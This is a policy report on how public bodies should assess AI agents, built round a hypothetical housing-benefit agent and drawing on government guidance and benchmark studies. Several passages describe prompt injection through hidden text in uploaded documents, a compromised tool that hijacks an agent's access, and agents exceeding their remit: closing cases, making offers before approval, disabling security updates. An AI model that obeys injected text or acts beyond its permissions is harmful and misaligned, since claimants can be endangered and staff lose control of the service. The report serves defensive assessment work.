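Some harms last even after an office corrects the error. The office can repay a missed benefit, but it cannot always recover the home a tenant lost while the payments were missing. If an agent sends a woman's new address to a violent former partner, the office cannot make it secret again. Monitoring after launch would catch such errors too late for the first person affected. The Government of Canada's guide on agents recommends a legal review to identify tasks that would be inappropriate for an agent because nobody could fully undo its actions.

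Changes are also cheaper before the buyer signs the contract. While several vendors are competing, a public buyer can ask each for a price on an agent that drafts payment changes but cannot make them, and compare the offers. After signature, the same request is a contract change that only one company can quote for. The right to test the software is also easier to get before signing. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to examine and test it for an audit or a court case, and a vendor has little reason to grant that right once it has the work. The Government of Canada tells departments to consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system, partly because trade secrets can limit testing.

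This argument depends on whether officials can foresee enough to make an early assessment worthwhile. The lawyers' warning about Robodebt and the consultant's advice on MiDAS suggest that they often can, but both governments went ahead anyway. So these cases support early assessment only if someone with the power to stop the project must respond to the findings.

Some faults of agents are foreseeable too. The Canadian guide on agents describes a hypothetical agent that is only supposed to draft replies. During a busy period it starts closing cases, because the ticketing system can mark a case as resolved when someone replies. A staff member who knows the ticketing system could point out this fault in a meeting, without having to predict the model's behaviour.

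### The case against

The most common objection to assessing agents in advance is that they are too unpredictable. The UK government acknowledges that an AI system has no final version to check, and Canada's guidance says that developers can't foresee every risk. An assessment that tried to predict every answer would be out of date as soon as the model changed.

Assessors can predict what an agent's permissions allow more easily than how its model will respond. If ordinary software blocks the agent from changing bank details, the assessor doesn't need to know what the model will do when a fraudster asks for a change. Permissions are harder to assess when harmless ones become risky in combination. For example, an agent that can read case files and send letters could send one person's medical history to someone else. An early assessment can reduce the number of surprises, but the public body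 will still need to monitor the agent in use.

Delaying a launch also harms people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent would cut the wait for a benefit from six weeks to two, and that 500 people apply each month. A three-month delay would make 1,500 people wait four extra weeks each, or 6,000 weeks in total. On this measure, the delay is justified only if the assessment prevents at least as much harm, for example 250 wrongful refusals that each last 24 weeks. The measure probably understates the harm of errors, since being wrongly refused for half a year is usually worse than waiting another month. Still, an assessor who counts only the harm from launching will recommend delay too often.

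The public body can avoid much of that delay by starting the assessment during the market enquiry, finishing it alongside the tests, and launching the low-risk functions first. For example, an agent could start by telling applicants which documents are missing, months before anyone decides whether to let it propose a refusal. The depth of the assessment should also depend on what the agent can do, as it does in Canada, so that a tool that books rooms does not go through a three-month review.

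A third worry is that assessments turn into paperwork, and there is some evidence of this from Germany. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials described governance as a process that starts with a new project or feature and ends with approval. Several called the relationship between project and compliance teams adversarial. Some reported "self-censorship", which meant scaling back a project before showing it to the people who had to approve it.

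A team that drops a risky feature because it expects hard questions may have done what the assessment is for. Leaving out a useful feature to avoid a slow process makes the service worse, and building it but omitting it from the documents defeats the assessment's purpose. The interviews do not show which was most common. All six officials came through a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may take more interest in AI than most of their colleagues. Officials whose project teams included compliance experts reported more success, which suggests that the adversarial relationship is avoidable.

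There is much less evidence on whether assessments reduce errors. The European duty does not apply yet, so nobody can have measured its effect. Canada has the longest record, but its guidance gives no figures on how many departments comply or how often an assessment changed a design. The Canadian government compiled the first version of its public AI register from published assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The published assessments alone therefore did not give the government a full picture of its own AI. This doesn't prove that departments skipped assessments, because many AI systems fall outside the directive.

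The case for a short early assessment is therefore stronger than the case for a long one. The foreseeable faults in Robodebt and MiDAS would have fitted on a page or two, and a decision-maker is more likely to read two pages than 80. The evidence does not support treating a signed assessment as proof that the service is safe.

### Why one approval is not enough

Under conventional approval, officials assume that the system in use next year will be much like the one they approved. Schmitz and colleagues describe five areas of governance for agents, and this assumption can fail in each.

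The first, distributed implementation, means that one agent depends on many parts and departments. An agent that answers customers' questions may need the IT department, the customer service team and the unit that controls the data. If the data unit changes what a field in its database means, the agent may start giving wrong answers even though nobody has changed the agent itself, and the official who approved the agent may never hear of the change.

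Visibility means knowing which agents the organisation runs and what each is doing. The organisation can set up a register of agents before launch, but live monitoring can begin only once the agents are working. Evaluation belongs before launch, but its results cover only the version and cases the team tested. A good score in spring is weaker evidence of how an agent will perform after it receives a new model in autumn, or in a winter when far more people apply for help with heating.

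Attackers develop new methods, so an agent that passed every security test may be compromised a month later, for example by instructions hidden in an uploaded payslip. Auditing, the fifth area, provides an independent check on the other four, and much of what an auditor needs comes from the agent's work on live cases. Schmitz and colleagues found no well-established audit framework for agents, so a public body can't order a standard audit and rely on the certificate.

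They conclude that the departments using an agent should take over much of the daily oversight, with a central team to coordinate them. Compliance offices that get involved only when a project reaches a new stage could not keep up with the number of events an agent produces. But this moves work to front-line staff, and the officials interviewed said that their colleagues already had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. Staff who use an agent every day may also trust it too much, which is one reason to keep some oversight outside the department.

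### What should reopen the assessment

Reassessment needs triggers that staff can recognise without a debate. For an agent, a reasonable list would be:

- a new or updated model, or substantial changes to the agent's instructions
- a new tool, data source or permission
- a new group of people, a new service or a large rise in the number of cases
- a change in the law or policy that the agent applies
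- a serious incident, a new kind of attack or a control that has stopped working
- the departure of the official who is responsible for the agent

Most of these come from existing guidance. Canada's guide on agents covers tools, data sources, permissions, scope and law, and its guide to the directive adds new groups of clients and new services. The UK toolkit lists model updates as a reason to reassess and warns that controls can become less effective. The last item follows from Canada's advice to pause or reassign an agent when its owner leaves. A new owner should read the assessment and decide whether to accept the remaining risk, rather than rely on the previous owner's approval.

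Not every change to a system requires a full new assessment. The Government of Canada exempts routine maintenance, security patches, server moves that change nothing else, and retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works. The retraining exemption is hard to apply to an agent, because a model provider may describe an update as minor when it changes how the agent reads one kind of letter. The public body can find out only by repeating its tests on the new version. If the results stay the same, a dated note in the assessment may be enough. If the agent will gain a new power, such as changing an address without confirmation, the responsible official should make a new decision before anyone turns that power on.

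Some changes happen too slowly to trigger a reassessment. Officials who once read every proposal may, after six months of mostly good ones, approve each in a few seconds. The control that justified the launch has then largely gone, even though the software hasn't changed. The assessment therefore also needs a fixed review date. Canada's guide on agents suggests a useful exercise for this review, in which experienced staff do some of the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results.

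## What the assessment of an agent should cover

To decide whether an agent may go live, the responsible official needs a full list of what it can do and what could go wrong with each action. Four recent guides cover most of that list. The Government of Canada bases its guide on two principles. Bounded autonomy means the agent works within explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, which makes harmful actions less likely. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return the service to a safe state, which limits the damage if a harmful action still occurs.

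Singapore's guide is more detailed. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), last updated in June, lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, concentrates on attackers and on agents that behave unexpectedly. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), written for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sets out four principles for US state and local agencies: to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail.

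The Canadian, Singaporean and joint security guides all recommend giving an agent a narrow task and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and keeping a way to stop the agent. They differ on which tasks suit an agent and how often a person has to approve its actions.

### The task and its limits

In a hypothetical example, a city's housing-benefit office, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, wants an agent to handle 1,000 requests each working day. The agent would read case records, draft letters for staff to send, change addresses, and propose payment changes that an official must approve.

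The assessment should start with whether the office needs an agent for the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest first looking for low-value steps to cut. If 300 of an office's 1,000 daily requests come from people asking whether their documents have arrived, an automatic receipt would deal with most of those 300. IMDA adds that fixed, rule-based software suits some tasks better than an agent does.

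If the office still wants the agent, it should write down what the agent is for and what it must not do. The housing-benefit agent must not refuse a claim, close a case, demand repayment or contact a landlord. The Government of Canada recommends labelling each agent with its permission level, such as "draft only", and showing users a short list of what it can and cannot do.

The assessment should examine the measure of success just as carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. If the housing office counted only the requests completed each day, an agent that answered difficult cases with a standard letter would score well. Counting reopened cases and corrections too would reveal that fault.

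The guides disagree most on whether a benefits office should use an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Housing-benefit files contain details of people's income, health and family, so this advice, read literally, would rule out the city's agent. Cressman, by contrast, gives a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits as an example of the playbook's intended use. IMDA does not rule out any sector and leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

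Canada has published advice on both sides. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also published the joint guidance, as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), while the Government of Canada lists checking applications for completeness against eligibility rules as one way an agent can create value. The security agencies may not mean their rule as an absolute ban, since they also describe controls for high-stakes actions. A city could reasonably treat the rule as the default and explain in the assessment why it departs from the rule for each action where it does so.

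### Every action the agent can take

Assessors should base the list of actions on the permissions in the connected systems, because a vendor's product description may leave some actions out. For example, the login that lets the agent edit an address may also let it edit the bank details on the same screen. This matters most for what IMDA calls computer use agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would. They can do almost anything their login allows, so the assessors have to list everything a member of staff could do with that login.

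They also need to find out what the connected systems do in response to the agent's actions. In the Canadian example, a drafting agent closed cases because the ticketing system treated a reply as a resolution. The housing office's payment system might similarly suspend a claim whenever the address on it changes, because the benefit depends on the home.

An action table for the invented agent could look like this:

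| Action | Data and permissions | A serious error | Can staff undo it? | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Read one claimant's file while handling that person's request | Uses another person's file in a reply | No, once an outsider has seen the details | Software matches the file to the request |
| Draft a letter | Read the file and templates; save a draft; no power to send | Gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | Yes before posting; afterwards only with a correction | A member of staff reads and sends it |
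| Change an address | Write to the address field only | Letters reach a violent former partner, or the claim stops | The field, yes; the consequences, often not | None in the city's plan |
| Propose a payment change | Read income and rent; add a proposal to a queue; no power to pay | An official approves a wrongful cut | The money, yes; an eviction, often not | An official approves or rejects it |

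Address changes in this service are riskier than payment changes, because an official checks every payment change but an address change takes effect without a check. The Government of Canada recommends a confirmation step for any action that changes a record, unless the impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it. An address change in this service meets neither condition. IMDA would also treat it as a point for human approval, because it edits sensitive data.

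Limits on consequential actions can provide a check in addition to an official. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends limits such as a cap, a fresh "are you sure?" to the person concerned, a receipt and a way to undo the action. The paper is concerned with agents that citizens use themselves, which may look to a service like an ordinary logged-in customer. The housing office could text the phone number already on file before changing an address. It could also cap the number of changes per day, so that a fault could not rewrite the whole register overnight.

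The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a related tool, an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", which covers design, deployment and monitoring. Whatever the format, the table should have a row for each action.

### Data and permissions

An agent may open someone's file because it was asked to and the system allowed it, even where a clerk would know that doing so broke a rule. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step.

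The remedy is to limit the agent's permissions to what it needs for the request it is working on. While handling Ms Ahmed's request, it should be able to open only her file. IMDA's rule of thumb is that no user should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The system also has to check permissions at each action rather than once at the start. If Ms Ahmed cancels at noon her brother's authority to act for her, an agent relying on that morning's check could still send him her details in the afternoon.

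A buyer can test these boundaries. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an agent system at City Developments, a Singapore property company, using seven user accounts and four business areas. The testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas they weren't allowed to see, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The housing office could do the same with made-up claimants before it connects real files.

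An agent can also misuse information it is allowed to see. In another test in Singapore, which IMDA ran with Google and two other government agencies, an agent helped with applications for social assistance. It was supposed to leave out personal details that the application did not need, but it included them in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received.

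One response IMDA suggests is giving the agent more specific instructions. Keeping the details away from the agent would be more reliable, and IMDA generally prefers limits that do not depend on the model following instructions. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, reports that its payroll agent never receives salaries, identity numbers or bank details, only a reference code for each employee. The housing-benefit agent could draft a letter with a blank for the bank details, which ordinary software would then fill in.

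The assessment should also cover the agent's data, because the other checks don't help if the data is wrong. *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that Irish public bodies that answered the centre's survey named data quality and data protection as the biggest barriers to using AI securely, ahead of technical infrastructure. According to IMDA, the company Cyber Sierra found that its agent gave inaccurate answers when several versions of a document, some of them expired, were stored together. The company fixed this by organising the documents by version and expiry date, without changing the agent. A housing office that stores last year's rent limits with this year's risks the same problem.

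### What staff can undo

An assessment should cover whether a record can be reversed and whether its consequences can be. When an action cannot be fully undone, the Government of Canada recommends previews, approvals and corrections prepared in advance, such as withdrawing a notice or telling the person affected.

The office should test its undo procedure before launch. If the agent gets 100 addresses wrong on Monday and staff notice on Wednesday, restoring Sunday's copy of the register would also wipe out every correct change made since then. The office needs a way to reverse only the agent's changes, and it should know how long that takes. The Canadian guide suggests measuring the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases.

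Requiring approval before an agent acts avoids much of this work but takes staff time. Canada's default is to have a person confirm each change. IMDA considers continuous oversight impractical at scale and recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

The difference in staff time is easy to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 1,000 requests lead to 600 letters, 80 address changes and 120 proposed payment changes a day, and that each takes two minutes to check. Checking all 800 takes nearly 27 hours, or about four people working seven-hour days. Checking only the addresses and payments takes under seven hours, or one person. The office might therefore let simple acknowledgements go out unread and check a sample afterwards. The agent would then need permission to send letters, and the office would have to reassess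 the second row of the table.

Approvals also provide little protection if officials stop reading what they approve. The UK Government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* suggests that some of the most significant AI risks may have mundane causes. An approval queue too long for the available staff would be one. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that officials are approving proposals without checking them, or that the proposals are good. To find out which, the office could occasionally add a proposal with a known error and see whether anyone catches it.

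### Hostile or misleading text

A housing-benefit agent reads documents from people the office has never met. Someone could upload a tenancy agreement with a line of white text telling the agent to replace the address on the claim. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent should only analyse. It can work because the model receives the office's instructions and the uploaded document as text in the same input and does not reliably distinguish between them.

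This happened in the Singapore tests. According to IMDA, testers had an agent interact with a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and in some instances the agent followed them to arbitrary web addresses. Ordinary users can cause similar trouble by asking openly. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A claimant might ask for a change of address and, in the same message, ask the office to delete a note about a partner living in the home.

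The Government of Canada describes a hypothetical document-scanning agent whose designers told it to ignore instructions in documents, removed links and scripts from the files, gave it read-only access, limited it to a few actions such as adding a tag or creating an alert, and turned off external sharing. The instruction works only if the model follows it, while the other defences still work if the model is fooled. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises against relying on a model's built-in safety features.

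To find weak points, assessors can trace each piece of outside text to every action it could influence, a method called taint tracing. For example, an agent might summarise a payslip in the case notes, then read those notes a week later while preparing a payment proposal. By then, nothing shows that the text came from outside, so an instruction carried over from the payslip that was harmless at first may influence the proposal. Each passage in the notes therefore needs a label showing its source.

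Documents written in good faith can also mislead the agent. An employer's letter may give a monthly wage without stating the period, and the agent may enter it as weekly. The assessors should test the agent on such documents as well as on deliberate attacks.

### People the agent may serve worse

As with income averaging, a low overall error rate can hide very poor service for a small group. Suppose the agent gets 2% of the 1,000 daily requests wrong, or 20 cases. If 900 requests come from people with steady wages and the agent gets 1% of those wrong, that is nine errors. The other 11 are among the 100 requests from people with irregular earnings, an error rate of 11%. The assessment should therefore name the groups most likely to have trouble and describe how errors affecting them would be discovered.

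For a housing-benefit office, these might include people with several short-term jobs, parents who share custody, separate households at one address, and people who write in a second language or have a relative write for them. According to IMDA, the recruitment software company X0PA trains its users to expect that its agents may misread unusual career paths and be less sure about candidates with little recorded history. Many benefit claimants would fit one of those descriptions.

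An agent can treat people unequally without giving wrong answers. One that passes every complicated household to staff may make few mistakes, but those households will wait longer than everyone else. The Government of Canada recommends reviewing escalation rates, user feedback and differences in outcomes between groups after launch.

IMDA's guide lists biased or unfair actions as one of five main types of harm, while the guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mentions bias mainly as something to monitor. A city that left the whole assessment to its security team could easily overlook bias.

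### Other agents and suppliers

The assessment should list every outside part the agent depends on, however small, along with who can change it and what happens if it fails or is compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that connects a third-party scheduling tool to its customer service agent without reviewing the tool's access. An attacker compromises the tool, uses the agent to reach account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. For the housing office, the tool that books appointments might be a similar weak point.

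IMDA counts an outside supplier as a factor that makes failure more likely, because the buyer can see and control less. If a product lacks features such as a record of the tools it has used, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or narrowing the task, for example by removing access to sensitive data. The pharmaceutical company MSD goes further and, by default, confines agents built into suppliers' products to those products. A city could adopt the same default, so that an agent in its document software cannot reach the benefits system.

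Agents that belong to other organisations are harder to assess. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a study by Gradient Institute for the Australian government that sorts interactions between agents by how they are governed. Under singular governance, one body governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules. In an open environment, agents may interact without common rules.

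The housing-benefit agent could encounter all three. It might pass work to the city's own translation agent, ask a tax authority's agent about someone's income, and receive a message from a landlord's agent. The study identifies some gaps that nobody can currently close. The city can't assess the landlord's agent, but it can treat the message like an unsigned letter, which may prompt a check but should not change a claim.

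### The accountable official

The Government of Canada holds a named owner responsible for an agent's results, even when the agent acted within its approved permissions. The owner needs a deputy during absences, and staff need to be able to pause the agent when nobody is clearly in charge. IMDA divides the work between senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users. The city can follow both approaches by sharing out the tasks but having one person decide whether to launch the agent. That person also needs the power to stop the agent without waiting for the vendor or the IT department to agree.

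The owner will have to decide what to do about the risks that remain. NCSC-IE states that public bodies must resolve risks found during design and development before they deploy a system. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain. Cressman recognises that small teams may not be able to do everything, and advises them to prioritise the measures most relevant to the agent's risks, document any gaps and the reasons for them, and plan to close them.

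For a small city, Cressman's advice is the most realistic, but it could become an excuse for launching with a serious gap and a promise to fix it later. The assessment should separate the gaps that must be fixed before the agent takes a given action from those that can wait. For example, the agent should not change addresses until staff have a tested way to reverse the changes, but a missing satisfaction survey can wait a few months.

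### The conditions for stopping

Officials are more likely to stop an agent in time if they have agreed the conditions beforehand. During an incident, there will always be someone who wants to wait for more evidence. For the invented agent, the assessment might set these conditions:

- If the agent puts one claimant's details in a draft or message to another, staff stop it reading records.
- If address changes exceed 120 in a day, the software blocks further changes until an official has looked at them.
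- If officials reject more than 10% of payment proposals in a day, the agent stops making them.
- If the record of the agent's steps fails, every action stops.

The thresholds are invented, and a real office would set them from its normal figures. They apply mostly to single actions, so the office can stop the agent from changing addresses without losing its help with letters. A complete shutdown would send 1,000 requests a day back to staff, and a manager who fears that backlog may put off stopping anything.

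Some stops should be automatic. In the Canadian example of the drafting agent, the safer design pauses the agent and alerts the team as soon as it tries to close a case. Staff also have a one-click stop button, which the Government of Canada recommends keeping outside the agent. IMDA advises blocking an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. Otherwise, the action might go ahead unapproved when the request times out.

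Many public bodies may have no written procedure for stopping an agent. GovExec (2026) reports that 29% of agencies in a survey had a documented kill-switch procedure, while 79% said they wanted human control over the highest-risk functions. A software vendor sponsored the survey and had an interest in showing this gap, so the figures are only a rough indication.

The assessment should also specify who may restart the agent and what they must check first. Otherwise a manager under pressure could switch it back on with the fault still there.

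### How many people one fault can reach

The guides name the factors that make a failure worse, but none of the four offers a formula for its size. The simple one below is original to this discussion and does not come from any of them:

people wrongly treated = requests per day × error rate × days until the fault is found and stopped

If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day with an error rate of 2%, and staff take five days to find and stop the fault, the errors affect 100 people. If better testing before launch halves the error rate, the number falls to 50. If better observability lets staff find and stop the fault in one day, it falls to 20. With both, it falls to 10.

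Human fallback reduces the harm to each person by shortening the time they live with the mistake, but it does not change any of these numbers.

The formula assumes that each request comes from a different person and that the error rate stays constant while the fault lasts. It works best for a fault with a clear beginning, such as a model update that makes the agent misread one type of payslip. Occasional unrelated mistakes may never show up as a single fault, so staff have to find and correct them one by one. The error rate should include only mistakes that get past the checks. If the agent proposes six wrong payment changes and the official rejects four, two people are wrongly treated.

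The number of days a fault will last is probably the hardest part to estimate, and an optimistic figure understates the harm. At the housing office's volume and a 2% error rate, a fault that lasted 22 months (roughly 460 working days), as in Michigan, would produce about 9,200 wrong results. An assessment that assumes five days should explain who would notice the fault by then, and how.

### Why a single red, amber or green score misleads

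Project reports often reduce a risk assessment to one colour, which doesn't show an official whether to pay for more testing before launch or better monitoring afterwards. The housing-benefit agent, for example, could be rated amber for a fault that affects 2% of requests for five days, or for one that affects 0.1% for 100 days, since each would reach 100 people. Tests before launch would have a good chance of finding the first fault but could easily miss the second, which the office would need better monitoring to catch.

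It also does not show what happens to those 100 people. One might waste a morning because a letter gave the wrong opening hours, while another might be put in danger because a letter went to a violent former partner.

When Dayos, a business software company, introduced an agent for its own IT support, it scored each type of request separately. According to IMDA, the scores covered how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

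One score for the whole product would have been too strict for password resets or too lax for security changes. But Dayos's scores are also open to question, because the company put access requests in the lowest tier as fully reversible, although someone given access by mistake may copy a file before anyone revokes that access. IMDA's account gives the savings in licence fees, $121,000 a year, but no error rates, so it shows how to divide up the actions but not that the result was safe.

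Broad categories are still useful for deciding how much scrutiny a project needs. MSD sorts its agents into five levels and gives those at the lowest level a quick review. Categories become a problem when they also determine the controls. Stanford University IT puts library cataloguing agents and tools that screen job applicants in the same group, with one list of safeguards for both. That list may be a sensible minimum, but the two uses need different checks because wrongly rejecting an applicant has different consequences from wrongly cataloguing a book.

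In the housing office, letter drafting might rate green, reading records and proposing payments amber, and changing addresses red. Averaging the four ratings would make the agent amber and allow it to change addresses, while using the worst rating would make it red and block letter drafting too. If the official decides on each row separately, the agent can start drafting letters in the first month, and address changes can wait until the text-message confirmation works.

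## How much testing is enough before launch

Before an official lets the hypothetical housing-benefit agent change addresses or propose payment changes, the office needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. A good test establishes an upper limit on the error rate, though no test can prove that an agent never makes a serious error. The official can then judge whether errors up to that limit would be tolerable.

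### What a clean result supports

If an agent's true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of testers finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 300 cases without a serious error. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n after n such cases.

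| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | People affected at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 100 a day |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 10 a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | up to 1 every ten working days |

If an agent handles 300 test cases without an error, the office can put an upper bound on its error rate but cannot estimate the rate itself. The agent might wrong ten people a day or nobody, and the office cannot tell which from the test.

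The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Ten rewordings of one claim count as closer to one case than ten, and 300 claims from tenants on steady salaries are no evidence about tenants with casual jobs. A sample can also include too few cases of one type of action. In the earlier example, 1,000 requests a day lead to 80 address changes, so a random sample of 300 requests would include about 24. If the agent gets all 24 right, the upper bound on its error rate for address changes is still about 12%, or about nine wrong addresses a day.

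One serious error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers fix the fault, testers need new cases to calculate a new bound, because the developers have now seen the original 300. A clean second run on the original cases is good evidence that the fix works on those cases, but it doesn't establish a new bound. The office should also define "serious" before anyone sees the results, because people may otherwise narrow the definition to fit them.

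The number of test cases needed depends on how much harm an error would do. For letters that staff read before posting, 300 may be plenty. For address changes, even 3,000 cases without an error would still be consistent with one wrong address about every 12 working days. At that point, sending the claimant a confirmation text would probably do more good than testing another 3,000 cases.

Checking 3,000 cases by hand at five minutes each would take one person about seven weeks. Software can do much of the checking if the testers write down beforehand what the records should look like after each case. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems this way on 555 customer-service and business tasks. In 650 runs, the reply to the customer was acceptable but the agent failed another check. One agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice, and the error was found only because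 the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. An office that tested its agent only by reading its replies would miss errors like this.

### How errors build up over a task

An agent's success rate on single steps can make it look much more reliable than it is on whole tasks. Recording a rent increase might take ten steps, from finding the claimant to drafting the letter. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so about one request in ten would go wrong. To get 99% of whole tasks right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

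Administrative work can take far more than ten steps. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of health-administration tasks, agents running on five different models averaged between 32 and 60 steps per task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 72% of 32-step tasks and 55% of 60-step tasks.

This arithmetic holds only if failures are independent and nothing corrects them. Real agents often do better because they can correct some mistakes, for example by searching again when a misspelled name returns no record. Failures also tend to cluster in the same difficult cases, so more of the other cases are completed without error. Per-step figures are therefore an unreliable guide to how often whole tasks fail, and the office should measure that rate directly.

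### Running the same case again

An agent may handle a case correctly once and get the identical case wrong the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. The results varied even though the researchers set the models, where possible, to always choose the most likely next word. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly overall. It improved more on customer-service tasks, but there were only 26 of these.

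Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that passes half the time scores 0, and one that always passes or always fails scores 1. An agent that always fails a task is easier to manage than one that fails it unpredictably, because the office can send every case of that kind to staff.

Newer models show the same pattern in office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workdays, with other AI models playing their colleagues. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. It therefore passed some runs and failed others on about a third of the tasks, where the result of a single run would have depended as much on luck as on ability.

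In one of those tasks, the agent had to reschedule a television programme. It did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it.

Overall, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks in these tasks and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. Letting them reason for longer cut failures to act when they should have by 30%, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%. This is worrying for a benefits office, where an agent must often leave things alone. The test set needs many cases where the agent should do nothing or ask a member of staff.

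The scores are probably lower than they would be for average office work, because the researchers accepted only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent matched them on discretion and did better on everything else.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader in the customer-service tests, was steadier. It averaged 85.53% over three rounds, and 78.20% of tasks succeeded in all three. It passed exactly 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had different results between those rounds. An office that compared only the totals would have missed these changes.

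An agent that reliably handles one case may still fail on others of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each of 33 routine tasks, keeping the operation the same but changing the records and values. One of the weaker agent designs completed at least one version of 33% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model, but did not complete all ten versions of any task.

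Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but some were still sensitive to superficial changes in how a request was phrased. New York's auditors found the same problem in the MyCity chatbot's answers about summer camps.

The housing office could therefore run 3,000 different cases once each to find the error rate, then run 200 of them five times each and test reworded versions of another 200. Running 1,000 cases three times each would not be a substitute for the 3,000, because repeated runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together.

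### Small groups behind a good average

In the customer-service tests, the systems averaged 56.35% on customer support, the hardest area, and 77.15% on travel, the next hardest. The best system on customer support scored 68.00% there but ranked 12th overall, so a buyer who chose by overall score would have passed over it.

An average can hide a high error rate among a small group of claimants in the same way, and a random sample will include too few of their cases to reveal it. If 40 of the 3,000 test cases are in Arabic and all 40 go well, the upper bound on the error rate for Arabic speakers is still around 7% by the rule of three. With ten cases from people who use speech recognition software, testers would have a 35% chance of seeing no errors even if the agent got one in ten of that group's requests wrong.

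The office can include more cases from small groups, say 300 each, and then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate. But this soon becomes expensive. Five languages and six types of claim make 30 combinations, or 9,000 cases, and covering disability would add more. The office has to choose which groups to test this way, and it should start with those for whom an error would do most harm.

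Matched pairs need fewer cases. Testers write the same claim twice, once in fluent English and once as a person with limited English would write it, and compare what the agent does. Because the facts are identical, a different outcome points to the language, provided testers run each version several times to rule out chance. Native speakers should write the versions in other languages, since machine translation tends to produce tidier letters than people do.

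Test cases for disability should reflect how disabled people deal with the office. Someone may dictate a message full of speech-recognition errors, reply in single words, take three weeks to answer, or have a sister write on their behalf. Testers who have no disability will not think of everything, so the office should pay disabled claimants to try the service.

When the office compares many groups, one may look bad by chance. If it compares 20 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A poor result for a group is a reason to collect more of its cases before deciding, and to have staff handle that group's cases in the meantime.

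Types of claim need the same treatment. Claims from separate households at one address may be few, but they go wrong in ways that ordinary tenancy claims never would.

### The order of tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that can't harm anyone and to involve real claimants last. The office should write down what would end each stage before that stage begins, and it can include some of those conditions in the contract's acceptance test.

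Testing starts with past cases. The agent works through closed claims on a copy of the office's systems, and testers compare its results with what staff decided. This reveals many ordinary mistakes cheaply. The old decisions need checking as well, because an agent that repeats a misreading of the rules would still match them.

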